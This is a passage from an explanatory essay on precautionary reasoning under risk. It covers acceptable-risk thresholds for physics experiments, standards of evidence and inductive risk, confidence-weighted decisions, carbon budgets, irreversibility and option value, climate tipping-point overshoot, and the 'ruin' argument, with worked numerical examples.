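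This counts only people already alive. Kent then supposes that humanity could survive for another billion years, with 10 billion people alive at any time and each living for a century. Extinction would then prevent 10<sup>10</sup> × 10<sup>9</sup> / 10<sup>2</sup> = 10<sup>17</sup> lives. That is 10 million times his round figure for the number of people alive, so if future lives count equally, the limit falls to 10<sup>−22</sup> per year. If humanity would last only another million years, the same calculation gives 10<sup>−19</sup>. Kent suggests asking whether killing everyone would be far worse than killing almost everyone. People who think it would not be have no reason to set the limit below 10<sup>−15</sup>.

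Neither limit accounts for the benefits of the experiment. Kent concedes that 10<sup>−15</sup> may be too strict, because the chance that physics research leads to a discovery that saves a great many lives could easily exceed 10<sup>−15</sup>. Counting future lives strengthens the case for caution, but it also strengthens this objection, since such a discovery might benefit people for a billion years. At probabilities this small, whether a risk can be ignored may depend on guesses about benefits that are as speculative as the catastrophe.

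Some officials at Brookhaven and CERN discussed a less demanding standard, under which an artificial risk of extinction is acceptable if it is smaller than the natural risk from asteroids, about 10<sup>−9</sup> per year. Kent replies that an unavoidable danger does not justify imposing an avoidable one on other people. If an industry killed 10,000 people a year without their consent, the far larger number of deaths from natural causes would not excuse it.

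## How strong must the evidence be before a danger counts?

The physicists who assessed the Brookhaven collider relied on theory, which implied that dangerous strangelets were impossible. Their conclusion was only as reliable as that theory, so someone had to decide how much confidence in it was enough to justify risking the planet. Requiring strong evidence before a danger counts keeps people from acting on dangers that don't exist, but it also makes them slower to act on real ones.

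### False alarms and missed dangers

Suppose a regulator tests 1,000 chemicals, 100 of which are harmful, but nobody knows which. Each chemical gets a score from an animal experiment. Harmless chemicals score 0 on average and harmful ones score 2, but scores within each group vary by chance along a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, so the groups overlap. The regulator bans every chemical that scores above a cut-off. Banning a harmless chemical is a false alarm (a Type I error), and leaving a harmful one on sale is a missed danger (a Type II error).

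| Cut-off | Harmless chemicals banned | False alarms | Missed dangers | Banned chemicals that are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 16% | 143 | 16 | 37% |
| 1.64 | 5% | 45 | 36 | 59% |
| 2.33 | 1% | 9 | 63 | 80% |

Raising the cut-off from 1.64 to 2.33 prevents 36 false alarms but adds 27 missed dangers. Whether that is an improvement depends on how bad a missed danger is compared with a false alarm. If they are equally bad, the strictest of the three cut-offs is best, with 72 errors in total. The middle cut-off becomes best when a missed danger is about 1.3 times as bad as a false alarm, and the most lenient becomes best at about 4.9 times.

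Better evidence can reduce both kinds of error. Testing four times as many animals would halve the random variation, and a cut-off midway between the two groups would then give about 20 false alarms and 2 missed dangers. But larger experiments take time and money, and harmful chemicals stay on sale while the regulator waits.

### Do scientists have to judge the cost of error?

In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that choosing how much evidence to require is part of science itself. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. That decision depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. Accepting that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison requires better evidence than accepting that a batch of belt buckles has few defects. Philosophers call this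 the argument from inductive risk.

Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists don't need to accept or reject hypotheses. They can report how probable each one is and let other people decide what to do. A laboratory studying a solvent can't know whether manufacturers will use it in a sealed factory or in children's paint, and no single standard of acceptance would suit both. In the chemical example, the laboratory would publish 1,000 probabilities and the regulator would choose the cut-off.

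Rudner had anticipated this reply. He thought that a scientist who reports a probability of 70% has already accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 70%. This is unconvincing as it stands, because a person can be 70% confident of something without deciding anything further. Heather Douglas made a stronger case in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000). She examined studies of dioxin, a toxic pollutant, in which pathologists disagreed about which slides of rat liver showed cancer. Researchers have to classify borderline slides before they can calculate a probability, and classifying a slide as healthy makes a missed danger more likely. They face the same difficulty when they choose a model to extrapolate from the high doses given to rats to the low doses people receive.

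Jeffrey's reply therefore addresses the final decision but not the choices analysts make in estimating the probability. They can partly address this by publishing results for each reasonable choice, but ten yes-or-no choices would already yield 1,024 sets of results.

According to Steel, the most common objection to Rudner's argument is that it relies on an outdated behaviourist idea of acceptance, in which accepting a hypothesis means acting in a way that would be appropriate if it were true. A toxicologist can advise a ban without believing that the chemical is harmful, just as a homeowner can buy fire insurance without believing that the house will burn down. On this view, the consequences of error should influence the advice but not the belief.

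The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson distinguishes between accepting a claim as scientific fact and acting on it. Scientists accept a claim as fact only on strong evidence, because later research will build on it and a false claim could mislead researchers for years. Policymakers may act on weaker evidence. In his invented example, nanoparticles mixed into pig feed cause liver cancer in some of the pigs, and some baby creams contain the same particles. Nothing suggests that the particles pass through healthy skin, but nobody has tested damaged skin. It would be wrong to teach students that the cream causes cancer, yet an agency could reasonably take it off the market until someone has done the tests. Hansson thinks the agency should consider the same evidence as the scientists and judge its strength in the same way, but require less of it before acting.

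Other versions of precaution change the assessment itself. They give evidence of harm more weight than evidence of safety, or assign a harmful effect a higher probability than the same data would otherwise justify. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Harris and Holm object that this would distort people's beliefs about the world and could eventually do more harm than good. Some philosophers answer that different standards are appropriate because regulatory science aims to avoid harm, while ordinary science aims at truth. But a regulator can get the same protection by lowering the required level of evidence, without misreporting what the evidence shows. Douglas's borderline slides are an exception, because the pathologist has to classify them one way or the other.

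### Scientific and legal standards of proof

A criminal conviction generally requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, whereas in most civil cases the claimant only has to show that a claim is more likely true than false. Lloyd, Oreskes and colleagues (2021) argue in *Climate scientists set the bar of proof too high* that climate scientists who study attribution (whether climate change contributed to a particular event or loss) demand more evidence of themselves than courts, regulators and policymakers need. They recommend that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, make more prominent use of the phrase "more likely than not", which matches the usual civil standard.

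Suppose a farmer sues an oil company over a flood, and the evidence makes it 80% probable that warming worsened the damage. That is enough to establish this part of a civil claim. A scientist who insists on 95% would testify that the link is not established, and a judge could easily take this to mean there is probably no link.

But the two kinds of standard are not directly comparable. A 5% significance level, the usual convention in many sciences, limits how often a test raises a false alarm when there is no effect. It does not make each positive result 95% certain. In the chemical example, applying the 5% cut-off leads to bans on 109 chemicals, of which only 59% are harmful, so it barely meets the civil standard. That share would be higher if more of the chemicals tested were harmful.

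The "more likely than not" standard suits compensation better than prevention. A court deciding who pays for past damage treats wrongly making a company pay and wrongly denying a farmer compensation as about equally bad, so 50% is a natural cut-off. A regulator who thinks a missed danger is ten times as bad as a false alarm should ban a chemical whenever the chance that it is harmful exceeds 1 in 11. For a possible catastrophe, the probability that justifies action may be far lower, and waiting until the danger is more likely than not would be reckless.

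### The self-defeat objection

Manson's catastrophe principle could forbid the same precautions it requires, and so could any rule that requires action on weak evidence. For example, such a rule could require banning an insecticide because it might poison farmworkers, but also forbid the ban because it might let malaria spread.

Steel presents this objection as half of a dilemma. The other half is that a weak version like Principle 15 seems trivial because no reasonable person would demand complete certainty. But some people do demand it. In 1993 the tobacco company Philip Morris started and funded The Advancement of Sound Science Coalition, which argued against acting on dangers such as passive smoking without full scientific proof. The weak principle rules out that argument but gives little help to an official choosing between two risky policies.

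Defenders of precaution have offered several replies that Steel rejects. Sandin suggests that context determines which danger a precaution addresses. When a surgeon prescribes antibiotics, for example, the relevant danger is infection, not the evolution of resistant bacteria. Steel answers that nothing justifies disregarding a plausible and significant harm of the treatment. Others say that the duty not to cause harm is stronger than the duty to prevent it. But the government causes any harm its regulation does, so this reasoning would count against the regulation. Stephen Gardiner limits precaution to cases in which, among other conditions, it requires giving up very little and is certain to avert the catastrophe. This rule is consistent, but critics reply that such easy cases can be settled without a principle.

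#### Steel's consistency test

Steel's own reply makes the idea of a proportionate response more exact. It has two parts:

- **Consistency:** the version of the principle used to justify a precaution must not also recommend against that precaution.
- **Efficiency:** among the precautions that pass the first test, the less costly should be preferred.

One version prohibits any policy that some scientific evidence suggests would cause serious harm. Suppose the evidence on the insecticide is as follows.

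| Policy | Evidence that it would cause serious harm | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Keep spraying fields and houses | some | none |
| Ban the insecticide | strong | $50 million |
| Spray only inside houses | speculation | $10 million |
| Switch to a new insecticide | speculation | $80 million |

The rule counts against current practice, but it also prohibits the ban. Both remaining policies pass the consistency test, and spraying only inside houses is the more efficient of the two. The test thus avoids a contradiction and also helps identify precautions that are less dangerous than the problem.

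Consistency helps less when every option carries similar evidence of similar harm. Some cancer treatments can cause a second cancer, so a rule that prohibits anything with some evidence of causing cancer would forbid them, even for a patient who will otherwise soon die. Steel treats the harm condition as adjustable, so he can change it to count only outcomes worse than a small risk of a later cancer. But the doctor must compare the risks of treating and not treating before knowing where to set it. In such cases that comparison mostly determines the decision, and consistency serves mainly as a check on it.

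#### Excluding implausible dangers

Hansson addresses a different source of contradictions, people's ability to imagine a danger in almost anything. A favourite food might have an undiscovered long-term effect, but so might whatever a person ate instead. He would therefore exclude merely possible dangers and count only those that specific scientific evidence makes more plausible than rival speculations that would lead people to act differently.

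His example is the claim that the vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella causes autism. Nobody can prove with certainty that the vaccine never contributes to autism in any child, but nobody can prove this of skipping ropes or ice cream either. The opposite hypothesis, that the vaccine protects against autism, is no less plausible, and well-conducted epidemiological studies have found no connection. There is more reason to fear that inhaled nanoparticles could damage the lungs, because asbestos fibres are known to do so.

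This is a good reply to the version of the objection that sets one remote possibility against another. It does not settle conflicts between two well-supported dangers, such as malaria and the poisoning of farmworkers, and Hansson accepts that precaution then needs help from other principles. His test may also work badly for unprecedented technologies, since specific evidence of a danger may not exist until someone has built them. The real dispute is then how much weight to give a mechanism that is coherent in theory but has never been observed, and Hansson's test does not resolve it.

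His approach at least requires people to revise their decisions. In 1974, eleven researchers called for a pause in some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, because the results might be hazardous. Scientists met at Asilomar in California the following February, concluded that the dangers were manageable, and resumed work with safeguards. Acting on weak evidence did little harm because the pause was short. Hansson complains that European law on genetically modified organisms still reflects the uncertainties of the 1970s.

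### Asking for more confidence when more is at stake

The IPCC reports probability and confidence separately. *Climate Change Assessments*, by Bradley, Helgeson and Hill, explains that the IPCC uses fixed phrases for probability, so that "likely" means a chance of 66% to 100%. The panel also rates its confidence in a finding on a five-step scale from very low to very high, based on how much evidence there is and how well it agrees. A typical finding, made with medium confidence, is that 1983 to 2012 was likely the warmest 30-year period of the last 1,400 years in the Northern Hemisphere.

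Ordinary expected-utility theory can't use such a finding, since it requires a single probability and doesn't account for confidence in it. The philosopher John Broome accepts the theory anyway and advises people to "do your best with probabilities and values". But the theory treats a guess like a measurement. It would recommend the same bet on the rocket and the untested ecological model described earlier, because both had a best estimate of 1%.

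In 2013, Brian Hill proposed an alternative in which a decision-maker starts with a narrow range of probabilities and widens it until they are confident enough that it contains the right one. Bradley and colleagues illustrate this with the chance of rain tomorrow. Someone's best estimate might be 40% to 60%, but they would be more confident in a range of 30% to 70%, and more confident still in 10% to 90%. The method only requires these nested ranges to be ranked by confidence, so it suits the IPCC's scale, which ranks levels of confidence without measuring the distance between them.

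The stakes then determine how wide a range of probabilities to use. Someone deciding whether to board a bus without a ticket can rely on a rough estimate of the chance of being caught. A government deciding whether to build a nuclear plant near a town needs more confidence in its estimate of the chance of an accident, so it must consider a wider range. One cautious rule for choosing between options, maximin expected utility, evaluates each option at the least favourable probability in the range and picks the one that does best on that basis.

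#### A lake above a city

Suppose a glacial lake could burst through its natural dam in the next ten years and do $20 billion of damage to a city. The government can remove the risk by draining the lake now for $300 million, or it can wait ten years. For simplicity, assume that the government would learn nothing by waiting and would not pay for drainage later. The break-even probability of a burst is then $300 million divided by $20 billion, or 1.5%.

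| Confidence required | Chance of a flood | Expected loss from waiting | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.4% to 0.6% | $80 million to $120 million | wait |
| Medium | 0.2% to 1% | $40 million to $200 million | wait |
| High | 0.05% to 4% | $10 million to $800 million | drain now |

At medium confidence, even the worst expected loss from waiting is less than the cost of draining the lake. At high confidence, the worst expected loss is $800 million, so the cautious rule recommends draining it. The recommendation changes without any new evidence about the dam because the government wants to be surer that the true probability lies in its range, and the wider range extends past 1.5%.

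Suppose the same lake sat above a single farm, where a flood would do $20 million of damage and drainage would cost $300,000. The break-even probability would still be 1.5%, so for any given probability of a flood, the farmer and the city should make the same choice if they go by expected value. Under Hill's approach, the farmer might need only medium confidence and could wait, while the city should drain the lake.

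The cautious rule uses only the worst expected loss in the range, which may seem excessive. A government could instead take a weighted average of the best and worst expected losses. With high confidence and equal weights, the average for waiting is $405 million, so the government would still drain the lake. It would wait only if it gave the worst expected loss less than about 37% of the weight.

Precautions can be dangerous too, and Hill's approach applies the same standard of confidence to those dangers. If engineers also needed high confidence about the drainage, they might have to allow for up to a 3% chance that the work itself would break the dam. The worst expected loss from draining would then be $300 million plus 3% of $20 billion, or $900 million, compared with $800 million for waiting, so the government should wait. Hill's approach compares the options and always leaves at least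 one permissible, unlike a rule that prohibits whatever might be dangerous.

It still requires someone to set a confidence threshold according to the stakes, though. Hill represents that choice with a measure of cautiousness, which differs between people. If they demand near-certainty, the range of probabilities for almost any novel danger runs from close to 0% to close to 100%, and so does the range for its remedy. The decision then depends on speculation again, and Hansson's reasons for excluding mere possibilities apply.

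The outcome also depends on which claim has to meet the threshold. A regulator who needs high confidence that a product is dangerous will allow most new products, while one who needs high confidence that it is safe will restrict many of them. AI developers apply the second standard when they add safeguards because they cannot rule out a dangerous capability.

#### Missing ranges

Officials would often lack the numbers needed to apply this to climate policy. Bradley and colleagues use the example of climate sensitivity, the eventual warming if atmospheric carbon dioxide doubled. In its fifth assessment, completed in 2014, the IPCC had high confidence that climate sensitivity was likely between 1.5°C and 4.5°C. It had only medium confidence that a value above 6°C was very unlikely, meaning a chance of at most 10%.

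Planning for a catastrophe would call for high confidence, but the IPCC gave no high-confidence figure for values above 6°C. Its high-confidence finding about the likely range implies only that the chance of a value outside that range was at most 34%. Requiring high rather than medium confidence therefore raises the upper limit on the chance of extreme warming from 10% to 34%. The experts would surely have given a figure below 34% if asked. The IPCC has since narrowed its likely range to between 2.5°C and 4°C, but the general problem remains when authors report each finding at only one level of confidence.

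The 2014 findings could have filled the gap by giving a range at each level, and Bradley, Helgeson and Hill have developed a formal model of how confidence and probability fit together in such reports. *The IPCC Uncertainty Framework* objects that the IPCC could not implement the model coherently and that trying to do so might mislead readers. *Navigating confidence–precision trade-offs in assessment* (Bradley, Helgeson and Hill, 2025), a reply to criticism of the model, describes it as an incremental change meant to make findings more consistent and help people use confidence in decisions. The disagreement matters for Hill's approach, because a decision-maker without published ranges has to invent them.

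### Carbon budgets

A remaining carbon budget is the amount of carbon dioxide that people can still emit while keeping warming below a chosen limit. Nobody knows exactly how strongly the climate responds to emissions, so climate scientists publish several budgets for each limit, each with a different likelihood of staying below it. A higher likelihood requires a smaller budget.

The IPCC's 2021 report gave budgets for 1.5°C starting from 2020. *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (Forster, 2026) updates them to the start of 2026. The last column shows the new budgets divided by 2025 emissions of 42 billion tonnes a year.

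| Likelihood of staying below 1.5°C | 2021 budget (billion tonnes) | 2026 budget (billion tonnes) | Years at current emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 130 | 3.1 |
| 67% | 400 | 80 | 1.9 |
| 83% | 300 | 30 | 0.7 |

In 2021, requiring an 83% chance of staying within the warming limit, instead of 50%, reduced the carbon budget by 40%. The same requirement now reduces it by 77%, and at the 2025 rate of emissions the 83% budget would have run out around September 2026. Most of the decline in the budget since 2021 is due to the about 250 billion tonnes that people emitted between 2020 and 2025. Some air pollutants cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, and a revised estimate of how much warming will appear as pollution falls accounts for about another 100 billion tonnes.

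Human-caused warming averaged 1.24°C over 2016 to 2025, and Forster allows 0.10°C for future warming from causes other than carbon dioxide. That leaves 0.16°C before warming reaches 1.5°C. At the central estimate of 0.45°C of warming per 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, 0.16°C corresponds to about 360 billion tonnes, counted from the middle of the decade. Emissions since then and a small allowance for effects such as thawing permafrost use up about 220 billion tonnes. This leaves about 140 billion tonnes, close to the published 130 billion.

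A planner who wants to be 83% sure has to prepare for a more sensitive climate. The budget of 30 billion tonnes implies warming of about 0.64°C per 1,000 billion tonnes emitted. Every row of the table uses the same measured warming, and only the climate response the planner prepares for changes.

These percentages include uncertainty about the immediate response to carbon dioxide, but not about how much warming would continue after emissions stopped. The budgets also assume large cuts in other pollutants, with methane falling by about half between 2020 and 2050. Depending on how well those cuts succeed, a budget could be about 200 billion tonnes higher or lower, which is twice the gap between the 50% and 83% rows. Forster notes that including the missing uncertainties would make budgets for low temperature limits negative at high likelihoods. A negative budget means the world would have to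 remove carbon dioxide from the air to return to the limit.

Publishing budgets at several likelihoods follows Jeffrey's recommendation, because it lets governments choose how sure they want to be. The assumption about methane is the kind of choice Douglas had in mind, and it can affect the budget more than the choice of likelihood does. Some announcements omit even the likelihood. In November 2026, the Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) put the remaining budget for 1.5°C at 150 billion tonnes, or less than four years of emissions, without giving the likelihood of staying below the limit, so readers can't tell whether that figure conflicts with Forster's 130 billion.

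Whether we require a 50% or an 83% chance of staying within 1.5°C no longer makes much practical difference. If emissions fell in a straight line, they would have to reach zero by early 2032 for a 50% chance and by mid-2027 for an 83% chance. Neither is realistic, and the United Nations Environment Programme now calls a temporary breach "inevitable", according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026).

The budgets for 2°C are much larger, at 1,050 billion tonnes for a 50% chance, 860 billion for 67% and 690 billion for 83%. On the same straight-line path, emissions would have to reach zero around 2076, 2067 and 2059 respectively. A coal plant that opens in 2030 could run for 40 years under the 50% budget, but would have to close about a decade early under the 83% budget.

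## When is a harm irreversible, and what does that change?

If the world warms by more than 1.5°C and later cools again, some of the damage will reverse and some will not. Telling them apart requires a threshold for irreversibility, but the term has at least four definitions, and a loss can be permanent under one and temporary under another. The choice of definition affects decisions because it can be worth giving up a guaranteed benefit to avoid a mistake that nobody can correct.

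### Four meanings of "irreversible"

In the strictest sense, a loss is irreversible if nothing could ever undo it. Extinction is the standard example, though some people hope technology will one day bring back lost species. Taken literally, this definition covers every loss. Sunstein (2008) points out in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* that time runs in only one direction, so someone who plays tennis instead of working has lost that afternoon forever.

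A second definition, in the IPCC's *Annex I Glossary*, calls a disturbed system irreversible on a given timescale if natural recovery would take "substantially longer than the time scale of interest". The panel's previous assessment compared the recovery time with the time the damage took. Under that earlier wording, a forest that burned in a day and needed 80 years to regrow would count as irreversibly damaged, but under the current wording it would not if the timescale of interest were 100 years. Soil that farmers exhausted over 200 years and that would recover in another 200 would count as reversibly damaged under the earlier wording, but as irreversibly damaged under the current one if the timescale of interest were 50 years.

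Other people call a loss irreversible when restoration would cost too much. This threshold changes with wealth, technology and public support, so the loss of a river might be irreversible in a poor country but not in a rich one.

The fourth definition covers the loss of something unique. Sunstein takes this idea from environmental ethics. He says such goods differ in kind from whatever might replace them, so a new forest of equal market value doesn't make up for an ancient one, though he also says they are not infinitely valuable. In *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (2018), he adds that a remedy may exist but not be enough, and that outsiders may never know whether it is enough.

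Whether a loss counts as irreversible can depend on the definition used. Suppose a company digs 60 cm of peat out of a bog. Peat builds up by roughly a millimetre a year, so the bog would take about 600 years to recover naturally, but ecologists could restore a working wetland much sooner for $40 million.

| Definition of an irreversible loss | Is the loss of the bog irreversible? |
|---|---|
| Nothing could ever bring back a similar bog | no |
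| Natural recovery takes over 100 years | yes |
| Natural recovery takes over 1,000 years | no |
| Restoration costs over $10 million | yes |
| Restoration costs over $100 million | no |
| The bog contained something unique | yes, if its layers recorded the region's past climate |

Both of these timescales resemble ones that researchers use. Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues (2024), in *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes*, describe two influential studies of climate tipping points that distinguish a "political" time horizon of less than a century from an "ethical" one of 1,000 or 10,000 years. The longer horizon includes slow harms, such as the melting of an ice sheet over millennia, but it also counts as temporary many losses that would be permanent on the shorter one. Melted ice sheets can re-form on geological timescales, though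 any species that dies out in the meantime will not return.

Buhr and colleagues reviewed 91 scientific articles in which irreversibility or reversibility played a substantial part, and about three quarters defined neither term. They recommend that authors state the timescale, the area and whose interests determined the choice. An ecologist and a forester who disagree about whether a forest can recover may have different timescales in mind.

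### The value of waiting to learn

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed why it can be a mistake to judge an irreversible decision by its average results. If better information is on its way, keeping a choice open until it arrives has an expected value of its own, which economists call quasi-option value.

Suppose the owner of a site can build on it now or wait. Building now yields 8 now and 10 later. Waiting yields nothing now, but later the owner can either build and get 10 or preserve the site. The preserved site is equally likely to be worth 30 or 0, depending perhaps on whether a plant that grows there has medical uses. Assume for now that nobody can undo the building.

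If the owner will learn nothing before the later decision, waiting is worth 15, because preserving the site is worth 15 on average and building later is worth only 10. Building now is worth 8 + 10 = 18, so the owner should build now.

If the owner will learn the site's value before deciding, they can preserve it when it is worth 30 and build when it is worth 0. Waiting is then worth ½ × 30 + ½ × 10 = 20, and the owner should wait.

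| Choice now | Expected value without learning | Expected value with learning |
|---|---|---|
| Build | 18 | 18 |
| Wait | 15 | 20 |

Learning raises the value of waiting from 15 to 20, and this difference of 5 is the quasi-option value. It doesn't depend on any dislike of risk, since the owner cares only about averages. The information has to arrive before the later decision, however, so waiting for a study is justified only if it has more than a 60% chance of being finished by then.

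Learning also lowers the probability at which the owner should wait. Without learning, the chance that the site is worth 30 must exceed 60%, but 40% is enough if the owner can learn. An official who ignores the possibility of learning therefore sets too high a threshold for protecting the site.

Sunstein compares such decisions to buying land that contains gold. Mining may cost too much today, but the owner can mine later if the cost falls. He proposes an Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle, under which regulators would pay a premium to keep their options open while they learn more. That premium should have a limit. In the building example, building now would be the better choice if it yielded more than 10 immediately, instead of 8.

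#### When restoration is possible

Now suppose the owner can remove the building later and restore the site at a cost of R. If the site turns out to be worth 30, restoring it yields 30 − R, compared with 10 from keeping the building, so restoration is worthwhile when R is below 20. In that case, building now has an expected value of

8 + ½(30 − R) + ½ × 10 = 28 − R/2

This exceeds the 20 from waiting when R is below 16, which is the switching point.

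| Restoration cost | Best choice now | What an owner who had built would do if the site were worth 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Below 16 | build | restore it |
| 16 to 20 | wait | restore it |
| Above 20 | wait | keep the building |

The owner should wait whenever R is above 16. This threshold is lower than the point at which it would be natural to call the damage irreversible, which is when R is above 20 and the owner would never repair it. If R is between 16 and 20, the owner would repair the damage but should still have waited. A rule that protects only sites that nobody will ever restore therefore protects too few.

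### When the precaution is irreversible

Precautions can also have irreversible effects. Sunstein notes that if a government delays an oil project in Alaska for five years, people go without the oil it would have supplied during those years. A government also can't recover the concrete it uses to build a dam against floods.

Suppose a coastal town can build a sea barrier now for $12 million or in ten years for $16 million. There is an even chance that, after those ten years, the sea will rise enough to do $30 million of damage. If the town would learn nothing by waiting, it should build now, because the expected damage of $15 million is more than the barrier costs. But if it will know in ten years whether the sea is going to rise that much, it should wait and build only if necessary. The expected cost is then half of $16 million, or $8 million, which is less than the $12 million cost of building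 now. The possibility of learning was a reason to protect the site, but here it is a reason to delay building the barrier.

If the sea is going to rise, waiting might also expose the town to D million dollars of permanent damage before workers finish the barrier. The expected cost of waiting is then ½(16 + D), which exceeds 12 when D is above 8, so the town should build now if the permanent damage would be more than $8 million and wait if it would be less.

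In climate policy, both waiting and acting can involve commitments that are hard to reverse. Some greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for centuries, and the money and materials in a new power station are also hard to recover. Sunstein describes the choice as one between "act, then learn" and "wait and learn", and he leans towards acting because the results of waiting may be impossible or very expensive to reverse. His conclusion is plausible for climate change, but it depends on how the two commitments compare, not only on whether one of them is irreversible.

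### Crossing a tipping point briefly

Some systems can cross a tipping point briefly and still return to their original state, although people often imagine that any crossing is irreversible.

A climate system near a tipping point is like a ball resting in a valley. As the climate warms, the valley becomes shallower, and at the tipping point it disappears. The ball starts to roll, but slowly at first because the ground is nearly flat. If temperatures return to normal, the valley reappears, and the ball rolls back unless it has already passed the ridge on the far side. In that case it keeps rolling away.

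Near many tipping points, a simple equation describes this behaviour:

dx/dt = ax<sup>2</sup> + r

Here x is the state of the system, a determines how quickly it responds, and r is the amount by which warming exceeds the threshold. When r is negative, the system has two states of balance, at x = −√(−r/a) and x = +√(−r/a). The first is stable, like the bottom of the valley, and the second is unstable, like the ridge. They meet and vanish when r reaches zero. If r is positive, x keeps growing.

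Now let the warming rise above the threshold and fall back along a smooth curve, a parabola with a peak of R that stays above zero for a time t. Solving the equation shows that the system recovers if

R × t<sup>2</sup> < 4/a

The mathematician Paul Ritchie and colleagues have studied this trade-off, which follows an inverse-square law, so halving an overshoot's duration allows its peak to be four times as high. The table applies the law to two invented systems. The slow one can just tolerate a peak of 1°C above its threshold for 100 years, and the fast one has a value of *a* that is 100 times as large.

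| Peak above the threshold | Longest safe overshoot, slow system | Longest safe overshoot, fast system |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25°C | 200 years | 20 years |
| 1°C | 100 years | 10 years |
| 4°C | 50 years | 5 years |

In most overshoot scenarios the IPCC considers, the temperature stays above the chosen limit for one to several decades. With a 1°C peak, that would be short enough for the slow system but probably not for the fast one. The formula is only reliable close to the threshold, so the figures for 4°C are rough. It also leaves out random variation, such as a run of hot years, which could push a system over the ridge sooner.

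The Greenland ice sheet responds slowly, so it might survive an overshoot that would destroy a coral reef. But ice that melts during the overshoot raises sea levels, and coastal towns may flood even if the ice sheet eventually stabilises.

If the overshoot lasts too long, cooling back to the threshold isn't enough to restore the ice. According to Global Tipping Points' *Irreversibility and permanence of change* (2023), Greenland's lost ice would take much longer to return than it is taking to melt, and the global temperature would have to fall below its pre-industrial level. One reason is that the ice sheet's surface sinks into warmer air as it melts. Air warms by about 6°C for every kilometre of descent, so a surface 500 m lower is in air about 3°C warmer and continues to melt in a climate that would have preserved the original ice sheet.

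Two climate policies could therefore lead to the same temperature in 2200 but leave different ice sheets, if one let the temperature overshoot for longer. A climate target that sets only a final temperature doesn't distinguish between them. To limit irreversible loss, the target would also have to limit how far and for how long temperatures can overshoot.

### Does ruin defeat cost-benefit analysis?

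So far, irreversibility has changed the costs and benefits, but they could still be compared. Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, argue that for one class of irreversible harm, which they call ruin, the comparison itself is a mistake. A gambler can win back his losses only while he has money left to bet. In mathematical terms, ruin is an absorbing barrier, a state that a process can enter but never leave.

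Taleb and colleagues first argue from repetition. A 1 in 10,000 chance of ruin may seem reasonable to accept once, but the same reasoning would justify accepting it again, and the risks would add up as they did for the regulator with a hundred products. They conclude that we should treat total ruin as inevitable wherever there is a genuine risk of it.

The second argument is about the size of the loss. They measure harm by adding up the destruction over the whole time it lasts. If destruction lasts forever, the harm is infinite, and so is the expected harm at any probability above zero. No finite benefit can compensate for it. They would therefore require near-certainty that an activity is safe if it might cause global ruin, and would leave local risks to ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

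The first argument is sound if the risk stays the same and people keep taking it. But someone who accepts a risk once, with good reason to expect it won't recur, isn't bound to be ruined eventually.

The second argument leads to implausible conclusions. If extinction is infinitely bad, a policy that leaves a 50% chance of it has the same infinite expected harm as one that leaves a 1% chance. Taleb and colleagues would avoid this comparison by choosing actions that can't lead to ruin at all, but humanity may never have that option, because asteroids and pandemics threaten it whatever it does. A government could instead choose whichever policy makes ruin least likely, but it would then have to accept any finite loss, however large, for the smallest reduction in that probability.

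The harm is also finite if humanity would have died out eventually anyway. If, as Kent assumes, 10 billion people would be alive at any time for a billion years, extinction would mean the loss of 10<sup>19</sup> years of life. A technology that gave people an extra billion years of healthy life in total would then break even at a 1 in 10 billion risk of extinction. Cost-benefit analysis would still work, though it would permit only tiny risks.

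#### What counts as ruin?

The argument also needs a harm threshold, because many losses are permanent but small. Taleb and colleagues give an extinct species as an example of ruin in biology, and they describe ruin for nature as an end to life "at some scale, which could be planetwide". If the extinction of one beetle species counts as ruin, then by their measure it is infinitely bad, and nobody should build a road that might cause it. But the principle hardly applies to most of the harms that people fear from genetically modified crops if only the end of humanity counts.

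They would answer that the important difference is between local harms and those that can spread through the whole world. This test is useful when probabilities are unknown, because scientists can often tell whether a harm could spread without calculating them. But the test doesn't show how bad the harm would be, since a modified maize gene, for example, could spread to every continent without doing much damage.

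Nuclear power shows that the line between local and global harm is a matter of degree. Taleb and colleagues accept nuclear energy in small amounts, because the dangers are local, but would apply the precautionary principle to large amounts. They leave it to direct analysis to determine how small is small enough.

They also rely on a probability threshold. They write that some risks are "practically of probability zero" and that an increase in the chance of ruin from 10<sup>−40</sup> to 10<sup>−30</sup> is not very worrying. That is sensible, but it contradicts the claim that ruin is an infinite loss, since an infinite loss multiplied by 10<sup>−40</sup> is still infinite.

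Some of the argument holds without the infinities. Repeated small risks accumulate, and destroying everything can be far more than ten times as bad as destroying a tenth of it. Taleb and colleagues are also right that doubts about a climate model are a poor reason to relax, because a less reliable model allows for a wider range of outcomes, including worse ones.

### Recovery from the collapse of civilisation

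The collapse of civilisation would be a catastrophe by almost any definition, but it would be existential only if the loss were permanent. If a war destroyed modern industry and left 500 million survivors, the loss would probably be irreversible on a 100-year timescale. Europe needed roughly two centuries to regain its pre-Black Death population, even though most of its institutions survived. Over 10,000 years, about as long as people have farmed, the same collapse could be a temporary setback.

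One reason to expect recovery is that survivors would start with domesticated crops, books, modern tools and huge amounts of scrap metal, none of which the first farmers had. Another is that people invented agriculture independently in several parts of the world, which suggests that it didn't depend on a single lucky event. But earlier generations have used much of the coal, oil and ore that was easiest to reach, and survivors might have to cope with a damaged climate or radioactive land. No global industrial civilisation has ever collapsed, so the evidence for both views is indirect.

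Even if recovery were always possible, a slow recovery would leave time for something else to go wrong. Suppose the survivors face a 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction each year until they have rebuilt, and that civilisation then regains its full value.

| Years needed to rebuild | Chance of extinction first |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1% |
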